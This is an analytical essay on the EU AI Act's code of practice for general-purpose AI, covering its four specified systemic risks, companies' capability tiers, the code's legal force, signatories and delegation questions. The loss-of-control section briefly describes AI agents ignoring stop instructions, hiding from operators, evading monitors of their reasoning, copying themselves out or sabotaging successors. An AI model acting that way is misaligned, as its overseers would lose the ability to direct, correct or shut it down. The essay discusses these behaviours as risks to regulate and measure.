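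The code's entry covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a company can list all four and have a usable threshold for only two. OpenAI's upper two tiers for this category describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI argues that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and that fissile material is very hard to get. METR's template also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, on the grounds that radiological weapons would kill relatively few people and that AI can't supply nuclear material. These are good reasons to put biology first.

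### Attacks that are large-scale or sophisticated, but not both

The cyber entry concerns "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which, read literally, means an attack has to be both. A crude scam that reaches fifty million inboxes isn't sophisticated, and a carefully planned break-in at one law firm isn't large-scale, so neither clearly qualifies. The agent that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a single company, but one whose platform many developers depend on. It is unclear from the definition whether that attack would count as large-scale.

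OpenAI calls its three cyber tiers "measurable thresholds". A model reaches the top tier if it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks on them without human help. Testers could probably agree on whether they had seen that. The boundary between the lower two tiers is much less clear, and two competent teams could test the same model and put it in different tiers. The lowest tier already includes material help with known methods, and one of its examples is campaigns against several organisations. The middle tier begins with "substantial" help to small organisations, such as automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets.

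Google DeepMind has one cyber level, which a model reaches when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. "Sufficient" means only enough to cause that harm, so the threshold depends on an estimate of damage.

METR's sample cyber tier, based on problems that take an expert eight hours, is far easier to check. But it measures the code's concern less directly, because a model that can solve exercises can't necessarily damage a power grid. A provider can define a tier by a measurable substitute for the danger or by a description of the danger itself, and so far nobody has found a good way to do both.

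### How reliable is reliable control?

Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The definition has no failure rate, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that ignores an instruction to stop in one of every 10,000 sessions. Most people would call a light switch with that record reliable, but an agent that runs a million sessions a day would ignore the instruction 100 times a day, and some of those sessions may involve a company's payment system. The definition also does not distinguish between an agent that is slow to stop and one that hides from its operators.

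OpenAI adds its own examples to this definition, including a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. These examples presumably draw partly on the Californian law, and they are more concrete than anything in the code.

Its tiers are defined by what a model can do. A model reaches the second tier when it can do long, complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI describes its tiers for this risk as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

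Google DeepMind's lower level applies when a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The GovAI reviewer calls this "notably vague" and can't tell which tests would decide it. The complaint is fair, but the wording should favour more caution when the company's tests are poor, because it can then rule out less. That only works if the company is honest about how poor its tests are.

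METR's template is more specific. It splits loss of control into two tiers:

- For AI research, a model reaches the tier if it completes, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.
- For sabotage, the tier is a list of outcomes a model could bring about inside a laboratory, such as copying itself out or making its successor misaligned without anyone noticing.

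The research tier is easy to measure, but a model could meet it while obeying every instruction. The sabotage tier is much closer to the risk, but testing for it means finding out whether a model can deceive its testers.

### Harmful manipulation, the hard case

Some company policies did not cover manipulation until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares that year's company policies with the code. At the time, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and had set aside autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks for further research, but it included manipulation in neither group. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its policy in September 2025.

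Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework mentions cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The July 2026 overview describes the framework in almost the same words but adds harmful manipulation. Either Anthropic extended the framework in between, or it left manipulation out of the announcement, which was mainly about the Californian law.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs. To recognise a distortion, a tester needs to estimate what people would have believed without it and decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. Suppose one model persuades 10 in 100 people to have a vaccine by explaining the evidence, and another persuades 10 in 100 to refuse it by inventing side effects. A test that counts changed minds would give both the same score. "Strategic" implies a purpose, but the purpose may be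 the user's rather than the model's, and a test before release can't show what users will want. The ability to persuade is therefore only part of the risk, which makes the risk hard to fit into tiers based mainly on capabilities.

The companies have also interpreted the definition differently. A model reaches Google DeepMind's level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations over the course of its interactions, and severe harm could reasonably result. The code refers to behaviour *or* beliefs, so on a literal reading Google DeepMind's definition is stricter because it requires both. OpenAI's definition emphasises influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Unlike the code, it doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers, so a chatbot that gradually misled one finance minister would fit the code's definition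 better than OpenAI's.

A campaign can succeed without changing anyone very much, which makes its effect hard to measure. If a model changed the vote of 1 person in 200, it would move 50,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. An experiment would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups to detect an effect that small, assuming an evenly split electorate and the usual statistical standards. No company is going to run an experiment of that size before every release. Companies could afford to test whether a model "substantially" changes people's minds, but that test would miss this effect.

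OpenAI concludes that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, instead of pre-release tests. This view has some merit because influence operations need accounts, money and an audience, which a company can sometimes see in how customers use its product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, credits OpenAI with regularly reporting how it disrupts malicious uses.

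But the code also requires an estimate of probability and severity, and a measurable tier, before release. According to its summary, OpenAI currently makes such estimates for the other three risks and is in the "early stages" of an approach to manipulation. The section on manipulation contains no tier. The full Framework may go further than the summary. If it doesn't, OpenAI has not done what Measure 4.1 requires, even if its reasons are good.

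Like OpenAI, other organisations find it difficult to define a threshold for manipulation. METR's August 2025 template has worked examples for the other three risks, but for manipulation it has only a note that a developer should define a measurable tier. Google DeepMind has written a threshold, but it calls the level exploratory and the research "nascent", and does not name a test that would show when a model has reached it.

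### Outside comparisons with the code

AI companies were setting capability thresholds before the code existed. METR found them in every policy it studied in August 2024, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. The code's drafters therefore asked for something large developers already had, which made compliance easier but did little to make the companies' thresholds more alike.

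Researchers have begun to compare these policies with the code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches companies' practices to the code's safety and security measures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets companies' thresholds beside Measure 4.1. It covers eight companies and lists a framework for five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The thresholds it quotes are mainly qualitative.

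This evidence is useful but limited. Comparing texts can show that a threshold is missing, but not whether a company's tests would detect a model crossing one. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the comparison also uses voluntary policies from May and April 2025 respectively, which predate the final code, rather than the documents the companies later wrote for regulators.

In its July 2026 index, published about two months after OpenAI's new framework, the institute still urges the company to make its thresholds "measurable, risk-tiered, and externally enforceable". Judging by the cyber and manipulation tiers, OpenAI has introduced tiers for some risks, but its thresholds are only partly measurable.

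### What the Commission has explained

The European Commission's report on risk responsibility, published on 28 October 2026, gives providers priorities and a detailed checklist, but it does not specify how much help counts as "significant".

The report's method could be applied to the four definitions, though. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then moves to the surrounding text and related law, and then to the purpose of the rule. It also takes account of proportionality and effet utile, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

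For "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", these steps lead to different conclusions. The ordinary meaning requires an attack to be both large-scale and sophisticated. But the surrounding text includes attacks on critical systems, and the purpose is to prevent large-scale harm, which a simple attack on enough hospitals would cause. The code favours purpose. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, signatories recognise that "purposive interpretation" is particularly important because AI is developing so quickly. So a provider that left simple mass attacks out of its scenarios would probably have little beyond the ordinary meaning to support its decision.

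Purpose is less helpful for deciding how much risk is too much. A provider can use it to decide that a kind of attack belongs in the assessment, but not whether 7 extra successes among 50 novices are too many.

### Whether open terms are a fault

The case for open terms is strongest where technology changes quickly. If the drafters had written METR's eight-hour cyber threshold into the code in 2025, they would have had to amend the code once that figure no longer separated dangerous models from ordinary ones. A company could also game a fixed test by training a model to do badly on the listed problems while leaving the underlying ability intact, and it would have little reason to look for dangers the list had missed. Under an open definition, the company has to explain why its tests are good enough.

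Khutsishvili (2025) goes further in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, arguing that the Act's definition of risk assumes people can foresee the harms of such models and assign probabilities to them, and that it gives regulators false confidence where they can't. Khutsishvili wants categories that everyone treats as provisional and revises often. Google DeepMind's admission about its harm estimates supports the criticism of the definition. The call for provisional categories fits the code less well than the Act, since companies already can and do revise their tiers.

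The case against open terms is that the company with the most to gain from a release also decides what "significant" means. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says that the final code has less detail on these frameworks than earlier versions, which leaves "a lack of clarity", and suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a consensus among companies. The companies already name the same four risks and use similar baselines for weapons, but they have not reached a consensus on tiers. A hospital choosing between two models can't tell whether Tier 2 at OpenAI is more or less dangerous than "uplift level 1" at Google DeepMind, and neither can a regulator without running its own tests.

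A company can reduce the danger of a vague threshold by deciding in advance how to treat uncertain cases. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. These rules are good, and they matter more than the exact wording of a tier. But OpenAI makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", and Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". An outsider who disagreed would have to dispute the judgment itself, because there is often no number to check.

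The arguments for leaving terms open apply mostly to the definitions, but most of the problems are in the tiers. Even if the code leaves "significantly" open for years, a company can still be expected to state that, for one model in one year, 10 successes among 50 novices are too many. If that number proved wrong, the company could change it and explain why. A tier defined by "meaningful" assistance is harder to correct because nobody can show that it was wrong.

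## What legal force the code has

A provider that signs the code but never sets a measurable risk tier for manipulation has broken a commitment in the code, but not necessarily the law. The legal duty is in Article 55 of the Act, which doesn't mention tiers. Following the code is one way for the provider to show that it has met that duty.

### Evidence without a presumption

Under Article 55(2), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard comes from a European standards body. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, a provider that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume the provider has met the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following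 the code creates no such presumption, but the Commission can weigh it alongside other evidence and reach its own conclusion.

Suppose a provider that has signed the code follows the open route properly and excludes discrimination from its list of systemic risks. Researchers later find that its model wrongly marks down 15 in 100 applicants who use a dialect, against 5 in 100 for a weaker model. If the provider had complied with a harmonised standard on identifying risks, the Commission would first have to overcome the presumption of conformity. Under the code, the Commission can argue directly that the provider failed to assess a possible systemic risk, and the provider can use its records in its defence. The records would probably be a good defence, since the Commission would have to explain how a process it had found adequate led to an unlawful result.

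No harmonised standard covers the duties in Article 55 yet, so the code is the only method that the Commission has officially endorsed.

### The original Article 56(6)

The code has this effect only if an official body endorses the text; companies' signatures are not enough. The original Article 56(6) contained two procedures that looked like endorsements.

The AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. Separately, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. A committee of national representatives would have had to examine that act first.

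The Commission and the Board published their adequacy assessment on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the code came out and one day before the duties began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Commission's assessment as an opinion that the code meets the requirements of both articles, and notes that the code is non-binding. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the endorsed text contains twelve commitments and appendices on identifying systemic risks. The endorsement therefore covers the list of four specified risks. The Commission never used its separate power to approve the code by implementing act.

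That omission mattered because Article 55(2) refers to "an approved code of practice", and only the paragraph on implementing acts used the word "approve". On a literal reading, nobody had approved the code in August 2025. Signatories would then have been in the same legal position as companies that had refused to sign, and would have had to demonstrate compliance some other way. The Commission's own questions page on the code supported this reading, because it linked using the code to demonstrate compliance with approval by implementing act.

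The European Commission took the opposite view in its guidelines of 18 July 2025, under which a provider can demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code that the AI Office and the Board have assessed as adequate. This is the better reading, despite the wording. If only an implementing act counted, the adequacy assessment would have had no legal effect of its own, and it is hard to see why lawmakers would have required one. The General Data Protection Regulation, whose wording Article 56 seems to follow, also separates the two steps. A supervisory authority approves a code of conduct, and the Commission can then decide to give it general validity.

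The Act did not define what general validity would add, though it was presumably more than the adequacy assessment already provided. One plausible interpretation is that the code would have become the only acceptable way to demonstrate compliance for all providers, whether or not they had signed it. The Commission could then have made the four specified risks compulsory for every provider in the upper level without the Parliament and the Council amending the Act. That would also have addressed the AI Office's concern, in the second draft, that systemic risk should mean the same thing for all providers.

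### What the Omnibus changed

Lawmakers removed this power in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the whole of Article 56(6) with effect from 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

| | Original Act | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code is adequate | The AI Office and the Board together | The Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
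| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Approval by implementing act, with general validity | Possible | Removed |
| Binding common rules if there is no adequate code, under Article 56(9) | Possible | Still possible |

The text now in force also requires the Commission and the Board to monitor regularly whether the code achieves its objectives. The Board has a weaker role in the assessment than before, because the Commission must take the Board's opinion seriously but can depart from it.

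Recital 41 of the Omnibus explains the removal. Codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so it is "not strictly necessary" for the Commission to approve them by implementing act. The reasoning is slightly circular, because general validity was the only thing that might have given a code more than limited effect. But the recital makes clear that lawmakers wanted fewer binding Commission measures and accepted that a code would remain one option among several.

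The recital also largely settles the argument about approval, because it says providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". It cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the mandate of a provider's EU representative. Lawmakers left the word "approved" in Article 55(2), although Article 56 no longer contains a procedure for approving a code. The word must now mean that the Commission has found the code adequate, because no code could qualify if approval still required an implementing act. The guidelines of July 2025 still mention general validity, but they are out of date on this point.

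The Commission can still make a common list binding by adopting common rules under Article 56(9), but only if there is no adequate code. The deadline of 2 August 2025 seems to apply only to finishing a code, not to a later finding that the code is inadequate. If so, the Commission could withdraw its endorsement and write the list itself, but it would have to conclude that a code it had helped to produce no longer covered the Act's duties. It couldn't do this simply because it preferred one list for everybody.

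### What a company gains by following the code

The strongest incentives to sign the code are in the Commission's guidelines, which explain how it intends to enforce the Act. In the table, the entries for non-signatories apply to companies that neither sign the code nor follow it in some other way.

| | Signatory that keeps its commitments | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| How it demonstrates compliance | By carrying out the code's measures | By "alternative adequate means" |
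| What the Commission concentrates on | Whether the company adheres to the code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| What the company reports | Its Framework and Model Reports | Its measures, and why they ensure compliance |
| Requests for information and access to models | Fewer, by implication | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Fines | The Commission may treat commitments carried out as a mitigating factor | The guidelines offer no equivalent |

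The Commission expects to send non-signatories more requests because it will know less about how they comply and will need more detail from them, including about later changes to their models. That is a fair reason, though the requests might feel much like a penalty to a company that receives them.

Signing the code does not guarantee a reduction in fines. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" take into account commitments that a company has *implemented*, depending on the circumstances. A signature is therefore worth little if the company doesn't do what it promised. Kroet (2025) noted, when the first signatures came in, that companies joining the code still had to comply with the Act.

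Signatories also get regular access to the AI Office through a task force that the office chairs. According to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined the task force, which first met at the end of January 2026 to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. Companies outside the group can read meeting summaries, but they have less opportunity to argue about how the office interprets the code.

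Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expected all this to make the code "the practical pathway for most providers". The American government went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Companies are under pressure to sign, but "forcing" is too strong, since one of the largest American developers refused and another signed only one chapter.

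### Who has signed

Kroet reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page that the Commission keeps updating, listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, and mentioned xAI separately. The Commission gives no reason for the lower number but warns that new signatures may take time to appear. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

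The total is a poor measure of how many companies use the list of risks, because the Safety and Security Chapter matters only to providers of models in the upper level. Soder and Prović report that the code's drafters expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at any time, while about 33 models already exceeded the computation threshold in July 2025. Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models present no systemic risk can limit its commitment to the duties in Article 53. Several of the smaller signatories may therefore never have to test a model for any of the four specified risks.

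### xAI, which signed one chapter

xAI signed the Safety and Security Chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. For those subjects, according to the European Commission, it has to demonstrate compliance by alternative adequate means.

The Act doesn't clearly provide for xAI's choice to take on only the heavier duties. Article 56(7) allows a provider of ordinary models to take on only the lighter duties, but it doesn't mention the reverse for a provider of advanced models. Whether xAI's choice is allowed depends partly on whether the code is one document or three. The Commission published three separately authored chapters but has generally called them one code. Its guidelines settle the matter in practice, stating that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the code "in that respect". A court is unlikely to have to decide, because the arrangement suits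 both xAI and the Commission.

xAI has the same duties on systemic risk as OpenAI or Google. It has to assess the four specified risks and consider others through the open route, including the kinds of sexual images involved in the controversy over its chatbot Grok.

### Meta, which refused

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the code. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, Meta cited legal uncertainties and measures that went beyond the Act. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path".

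The complaint about scope has some basis, because a signatory must treat all four specified risks as systemic, even those that may not meet the Act's definition for its model. Under the Act alone, a company whose advanced image generator can barely answer chemistry questions could probably rule out the risk of chemical weapons in a paragraph.

But Article 55 still applies in full to companies that refuse to sign the code. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same four duties as a signatory, and it has to persuade the Commission that it has met them.

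### Alternative adequate means

The Act doesn't define "alternative adequate means". Article 55(2) requires a provider that doesn't adhere to an approved code or comply with a harmonised standard to "demonstrate" such means "for assessment by the Commission". It doesn't require the provider to wait for a favourable assessment before releasing the model, so the provider bears the risk that the Commission will find its means inadequate.

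In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission says it expects providers that have not signed the code to report the measures they have taken and explain how these ensure compliance. Providers should submit these reports through EU SEND, a secure platform. The explanation could, for example, be a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in an adequate code.

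A company that rejected the code could end up explaining, measure by measure, how its approach differs. The guidelines offer this comparison only as an example and aren't binding, so the company could decline and argue directly from the Act. It would need to be confident in that argument, because the AI Office has a small staff and a published list, and will almost certainly make the comparison itself if the company doesn't.

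The easiest alternative is to copy the chapter without signing it. A gap analysis would find no gaps, and the company could later change its methods without withdrawing from anything. It would give up its place in the task force and might still receive more requests for information. A company whose main objection is political might accept these disadvantages.

### Defending a different list of risks

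Article 3(65) binds every provider in the upper level. The list of four risks binds nobody directly, and even a signatory accepts it voluntarily. The list still influences what the Commission expects of everyone, because it is the only detailed account of systemic risk that the Commission has endorsed. Soder and Prović similarly think that the code as a whole shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act.

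The adequacy assessment limits that influence. The Commission and the Board found that the code covers the duties in Article 55, but they did not find that anything less would fail to cover them. A non-signatory can therefore accept the assessment and still argue that a different list of risks satisfies the Act.

How well this would work depends on how the provider's list differs from the code's. A provider would not have to defend a longer list. It also should not matter much if the provider groups the risks differently, for example by how harm arises, as Hugging Face proposed, as long as the list covers the same dangers.

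Leaving out one of the four risks altogether is harder to justify. Recital 110 mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control, so a provider of a capable language model would have a very weak case for ignoring any of those three. Article 55 also refers to *possible* systemic risks, so a provider can't skip the assessment just because it expects to find that the risk isn't systemic. By the time it has enough evidence to justify the omission, it has done much of the assessment.

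Manipulation is the risk that a non-signatory could most plausibly leave off its list. The recital mentions disinformation but not persuasion in general, and companies have struggled to define a threshold for manipulation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a non-signatory's advanced model changes the minds of 12 in 100 people in an experiment and a much weaker model changes 11. With enough participants, the provider could reasonably argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If its model had persuaded 25 in 100, the argument would fail. A signatory would have to keep manipulation on its list with either result, which makes this the clearest example of how staying outside the code changes what a provider has to do.

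A provider that hasn't signed the code doesn't have to start from the examples in the code's Appendix 1.1, which include non-discrimination. But it still needs a reason to leave discrimination out, since Article 3(65) of the Act covers fundamental rights and recital 110 mentions harmful bias. That decision may be harder to defend than the same decision by a signatory, even if their models are equally biased, because the non-signatory has only its own reasoning to rely on and can't point to a process the Commission has found adequate.

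The Omnibus also makes it harder for providers to justify not measuring bias by saying that they cannot lawfully use data on ethnicity or health to look for it. A new Article 4a allows providers of models to process such data, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article explicitly does not oblige them to look for such bias.

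Lawmakers used the same Omnibus to ban AI systems designed to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce either without adequate safeguards. The ban binds companies whether or not they signed the code. But it covers AI systems, not the models they are built on, so a developer that only supplies a model to others still has to decide for itself whether this material is a systemic risk.

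## Whether the delegation is lawful and who answers for it

A company that refuses to sign the code can defend its own list of risks, but the Commission will probably compare that list with the code's. The thirteen outside experts who wrote the code therefore have a good deal of influence over what an EU law means in practice. Critics doubt that lawmakers were entitled to hand over the choice of risks, and complain that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

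### What lawmakers may delegate

EU treaty law lets lawmakers leave two kinds of detail to the Commission. Article 290 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) covers one kind, delegated acts, which "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of this power, and the essential elements must stay in the law itself. Lawmakers can also reserve the right to revoke the power or block a particular act.

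Article 291 of the same treaty covers implementing acts, which the Commission adopts when a binding law must be carried out under uniform conditions. An implementing act may not add to the law. Member states supervise these acts, usually through a committee of national representatives.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the training computation threshold by delegated act, and it could adopt common rules by implementing act if there were no adequate code. The code is neither kind of act, so the safeguards for those acts don't apply to it. The Parliament can block a new threshold but not a new list of risks, which is odd, because the list affects a provider's work at least as much.

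### The case about border patrols

In a case about patrols at sea, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what lawmakers must decide themselves. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control, allowed additional surveillance measures if they concerned only non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let guards stop, search and seize ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Parliament agreed with the aims but argued that only a new law could give guards such powers.

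The Parliament won in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), case C-355/10, where the judges held that the legislature cannot delegate rules that "require political choices". The patrol rules required such choices for two reasons. Deciding whether guards must, may or must not use force meant weighing conflicting interests, and the powers could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The judges also held that a court must be able to review what lawmakers treat as essential, using objective factors and taking account of the field concerned.

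This test is not very precise. According to the abstract of a case note on europeansources.info, the Court missed a chance to clarify the line between essential and non-essential elements, and the idea of political choices does little to help.

### Is the choice of risks essential?

The negotiators who wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 cited this judgment in a footnote. They argued that a code may not narrow what lawmakers have agreed, but the Act they negotiated makes the broadest version of that argument hard to defend. Under Article 56 (as amended, reproduced on euaiact.com), codes should identify the types of systemic risk. If that task is essential, the negotiators themselves had no right to leave it to codes.

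A narrower version of the objection is stronger. Lawmakers decided in Article 3(65) that harm to fundamental rights can make a risk systemic, so a code cannot rule this out. The final code largely avoids this objection because signatories have to consider risks to fundamental rights through the open route.

There is still a good case that choosing the four specified risks was political in the Court's sense. Deciding whether every signatory must assess discrimination means weighing the interests of rejected job applicants against the costs to developers. The drafters changed their answer between December 2024 and March 2025 without citing new evidence about bias, which suggests the question was not purely technical.

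But the border case differs from this one in two ways. The Schengen Borders Code had no rules on what guards could do to the ships and people they stopped, so the Council had to write them itself. The drafters of the code of practice had to work within the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, its five protected interests and the examples in recital 110. The Council's rules also gave officials power over people, including the power to detain them. Leaving discrimination off the list of specified risks may protect job applicants less well, but it gives no one that kind of power over them.

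Defenders of the code can also reply that it is voluntary and that Article 3(65) still governs. The Council took a similar approach in the border case, where part of its decision consisted of "non-binding" guidelines on rescue at sea. The CJEU found that the guidelines were in effect binding, because they formed part of the plan for each operation and an officer had to monitor whether participants carried out the plan correctly.

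The label is more accurate for the code because a company under pressure to sign can still refuse and comply with the law in another way, an option that countries taking part in a Frontex operation did not have.

The essential-elements objection therefore probably fails against the code as it stands. It would be much stronger if the Commission adopted binding common rules with a closed list of four risks. Every provider would then have to use a list narrower than the definition lawmakers adopted, and an implementing act cannot amend a law in that way.

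### Ebers's objections to the third draft

The legal scholar Martin Ebers objected that the third draft of the code added requirements to the Act, whereas the negotiators had complained that it removed something. His *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, published on Verfassungsblog in April 2025, pointed out that the draft required an external risk assessment before a provider released a model with systemic risk, while the Act requires only adversarial testing. The draft also contained copyright measures with no basis in the Act, such as a duty to make reasonable efforts to find out how other people's web crawlers had collected protected content. Ebers warned that the code could become a "Trojan horse" for reshaping the Act without democratic procedures.

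Ebers also objected to how the experts were drafting the code. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies write harmonised standards, but the only rules for codes are in Article 56, which covers little more than whom the AI Office may invite. Ebers said that the process was rushed and had far too many participants, that the academics leading it often had no legal training or experience of technical standards, and that neither the Parliament nor the member states had any real part in it.

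Some of these objections no longer apply. Ebers assumed that the Commission would approve the code by implementing act and that following the code would create a presumption of conformity. Neither happened, because the Commission and the AI Board only assessed the code as adequate. The Commission therefore can't have exceeded its implementing powers in approving it.

Alexander Peukert, a law professor who has published a study of the drafting, says Ebers was also wrong about the Parliament, because the drafters consulted it in every round. Peukert co-chaired the work on the code's copyright chapter, so his study is partly an insider's account. The Parliament had no vote, however, and could not have stopped the text.

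Peukert largely agrees with Ebers about the member states. The AI Board's steering group on general-purpose models was set up only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and the Board mostly advised or observed. National authorities had no influence, probably because none was operating before the process ended.

The complaint about added duties is still relevant, since the final chapter also requires outside evaluators in most cases. The adequacy assessment does not resolve it, because the Commission and the Board had to decide whether the code covered the duties in the Act, and a code can cover those duties and still add others. But an extra duty in a voluntary document does limited harm, because a company that objects to outside evaluators can decline to sign and show that its own tests are good enough.

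Omissions may be more serious. If the code's list is too short, a signatory could carry out every measure and still miss a risk that the Act covers. The Commission might miss that risk too, because it concentrates on whether signatories follow the code.

### Is the code part of EU law?

Ebers had "little doubt" that the Court would recognise the code as part of EU law, as it has done with harmonised standards. The Court first did so in *James Elliott* (2016), which began as a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of building material. The Irish court asked whether the CJEU could interpret a harmonised standard, and the CJEU held that it could, partly because such standards belong to EU law (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). This was a considerable step because harmonised standards are non-binding specifications that private bodies draft at the Commission's request, as Cuccuru points out in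 *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*.

*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads the case narrowly, treating the phrase "part of Union law" as relevant only to the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. This reading is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's *Public.Resource.Org en Right to Know v Commissie* (2024), which did not involve a question from a national court. The Commission had refused to give two organisations copies of harmonised standards. The Court held that the standards form part of EU law "owing to their legal effects" and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

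The code has weaker legal effects than those standards. Verfassungsblog (2024) attributes the Court's reasoning to the standards' "mandatory legal effects", and Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?* describes the judgment as concerning standards that grant a presumption of conformity. The code grants no such presumption, so anyone who relies on these two cases has to show that a weaker effect is enough.

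One argument for extending them is that the Commission was more closely involved in the code than it usually is in a standard. The AI Office chose the drafters and organised their work, and the Commission then endorsed the result. Peukert's view that the adequacy assessment made the code part of EU law is plausible, but no court has ruled on it.

If Peukert is right, a national court could ask the CJEU what the code means, for example whether a cyberattack must be both large-scale and sophisticated to count. The code would still be voluntary, like harmonised standards. The right of access that the organisations won in 2024 would add little, since the code has been public from the start.

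### Who could bring a challenge

Member states, the Parliament and the Council can ask the CJEU to annul an EU act without proving that it affects them. In the border case, the Parliament could sue even though it had not blocked the rules when it had the chance.

They would need a binding act to annul, though. Independent experts wrote the code, so the obvious target is the adequacy assessment of August 2025, and the Court might find that an opinion on a voluntary document has no binding effect. The treaty also allows only two months to bring such an action. That period ended long ago, though an assessment of a revised code would presumably start a new one. There is little sign that the Parliament would want to bring an action. Peukert quotes its leading members on the file, who called the final text "a compromise that retains core protections".

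Companies do sometimes win cases about the form of a Commission measure. CJEU's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release, reports that Meta and TikTok persuaded the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decisions that set their supervisory fees. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, but the law required a delegated act. The judges called the method "essential", meaning that nobody could calculate the fee without it, whereas the judges in the border case had used the word for matters that only lawmakers could decide. The victory was also limited, because the court kept the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected its mistake.

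Meta and TikTok could sue because the Commission had addressed decisions to them, but the adequacy assessment does not order any company to do anything. Signatories also have very little reason to challenge it, because they chose to rely on the code and, if the challenge succeeded, they would lose their easiest way of showing that they comply with the Act.

The most likely challenger is a company that refuses to sign the code and that the Commission later fines for leaving out a risk such as manipulation. It could appeal against the fine and argue that the Commission had treated a voluntary list as law. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would find it much harder to bring a challenge, because private individuals generally have to show that an EU act concerns them directly and individually, and an opinion about a code for AI developers hardly does.

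### Who wrote the code

A court is unlikely to review the list soon, so it matters whether the people who made it can be held to account in other ways. The AI Office appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and they worked unpaid. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. The people who wrote the risk taxonomy therefore had to interpret a difficult legal definition without a legal background, although the AI Office gave them legal advice.

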